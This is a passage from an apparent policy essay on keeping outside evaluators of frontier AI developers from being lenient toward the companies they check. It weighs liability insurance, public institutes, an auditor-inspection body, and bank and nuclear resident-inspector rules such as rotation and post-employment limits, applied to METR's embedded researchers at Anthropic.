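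AI Frontiers would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that an insurer would lose its own money if it judged a developer too leniently. This gives the insurer a better incentive than the other arrangements, at least for accidents it would have to pay for, but it might pay only a small part of the cost of a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented figures, that a policy pays out at most $1 billion, the yearly premium is $30 million, and the chance of an accident that causes $50 billion of harm is 2 per cent a year. On average, the insurer would pay out $20 million a year and make $10 million, while the public would suffer $1 billion of harm a year. The insurer would therefore have a financial reason to cover a developer that most people would want stopped. It might also sell the policy cheaply to win business from a competitor, and it has few past accidents on which to base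 a price.

A public institute has no client to lose, and it can pay its evaluators regardless of what they find. But a government that hopes to attract AI investment may prefer a mild report, and an institute with no legal right to see a model needs the developer's permission, as METR does. The EU's AI Act addresses the lack of access by letting the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models and fine developers that refuse. Public institutes' greatest difficulty would probably be matching private salaries.

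Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, but a separate body now inspects the auditors. In the United States, a nonprofit corporation has since 2002 decided who may audit listed companies, investigated auditors and fined them. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but this reform did not pass.

A similar body for AI would help with problems the evaluator and developer cannot settle between themselves. If METR disputes a redaction, it cannot reveal what Anthropic removed, so readers have to guess who is right. An inspector who had seen both versions could tell them. The inspectors would need to be independent of the evaluators as well as the developers. In Gujarat, the colleges that repeated the readings never audited the same class of factory, so they were not checking their competitors. In AI,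 a dozen organisations do much of this work, so if evaluators served as inspectors, two of them might soon end up checking each other.

No single arrangement removes every reason for evaluators to be lenient. A public body would remove the most if it assigned evaluators, paid them from a compulsory levy and had some of their work repeated. This would also be closest to the system that worked in Gujarat, but it would need legislation. Until then, developers could let an outside body choose from a list of evaluators they have already accepted, which would mean giving up little except control over the choice.

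### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the way regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The arrangements are similar in providing offices and laptops, but a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, and the law gives them a right to see its records. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants, whether or not the operator approves of them.

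The banking and nuclear industries pay for much of their own supervision. National banks pay fees to their regulator, and nuclear operators' fees cover most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget. These fees work like a pooled fund, except that they are backed by a legislature and a company cannot reduce its bill by complaining about an inspector.

Overseers who work in a company's building for years can still become too sympathetic to the company. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore limits resident inspectors to seven years at one site. Rotation means losing some expertise, because each newcomer has to learn the plant. For METR's six people at Anthropic, a shorter limit might make sense, since AI companies change quickly. If each person served two years and three were replaced every year, the team would always have three people with at least a year's experience. Rotation alone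 may not be enough, however. Factories in Gujarat had to change auditors after three years, but they could choose a lenient replacement.

US law also limits the jobs bank examiners can take after they leave. A senior examiner who had broad responsibility for a particular bank for at least two of her last 12 months in the job may not work for that bank for a year after she leaves. This rule is based on the examiner's role, and it addresses a conflict that California left uncovered when it dropped a similar rule for AI auditors. It reduces the temptation to use a long assignment to win a job at the bank, though an examiner can still take one after the year ends.

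For an embedded AI evaluator, the burden would depend on what other work she could do that year. Anthropic would probably not want her to take its secrets straight to a rival, so she might be unable to work for any leading developer. Her employer could keep her on unrelated research until the year was up. If METR did this for two of its six people each year, at a cost of $300,000 each, it would spend $600,000, or less than 1 per cent of what it raised in six months.
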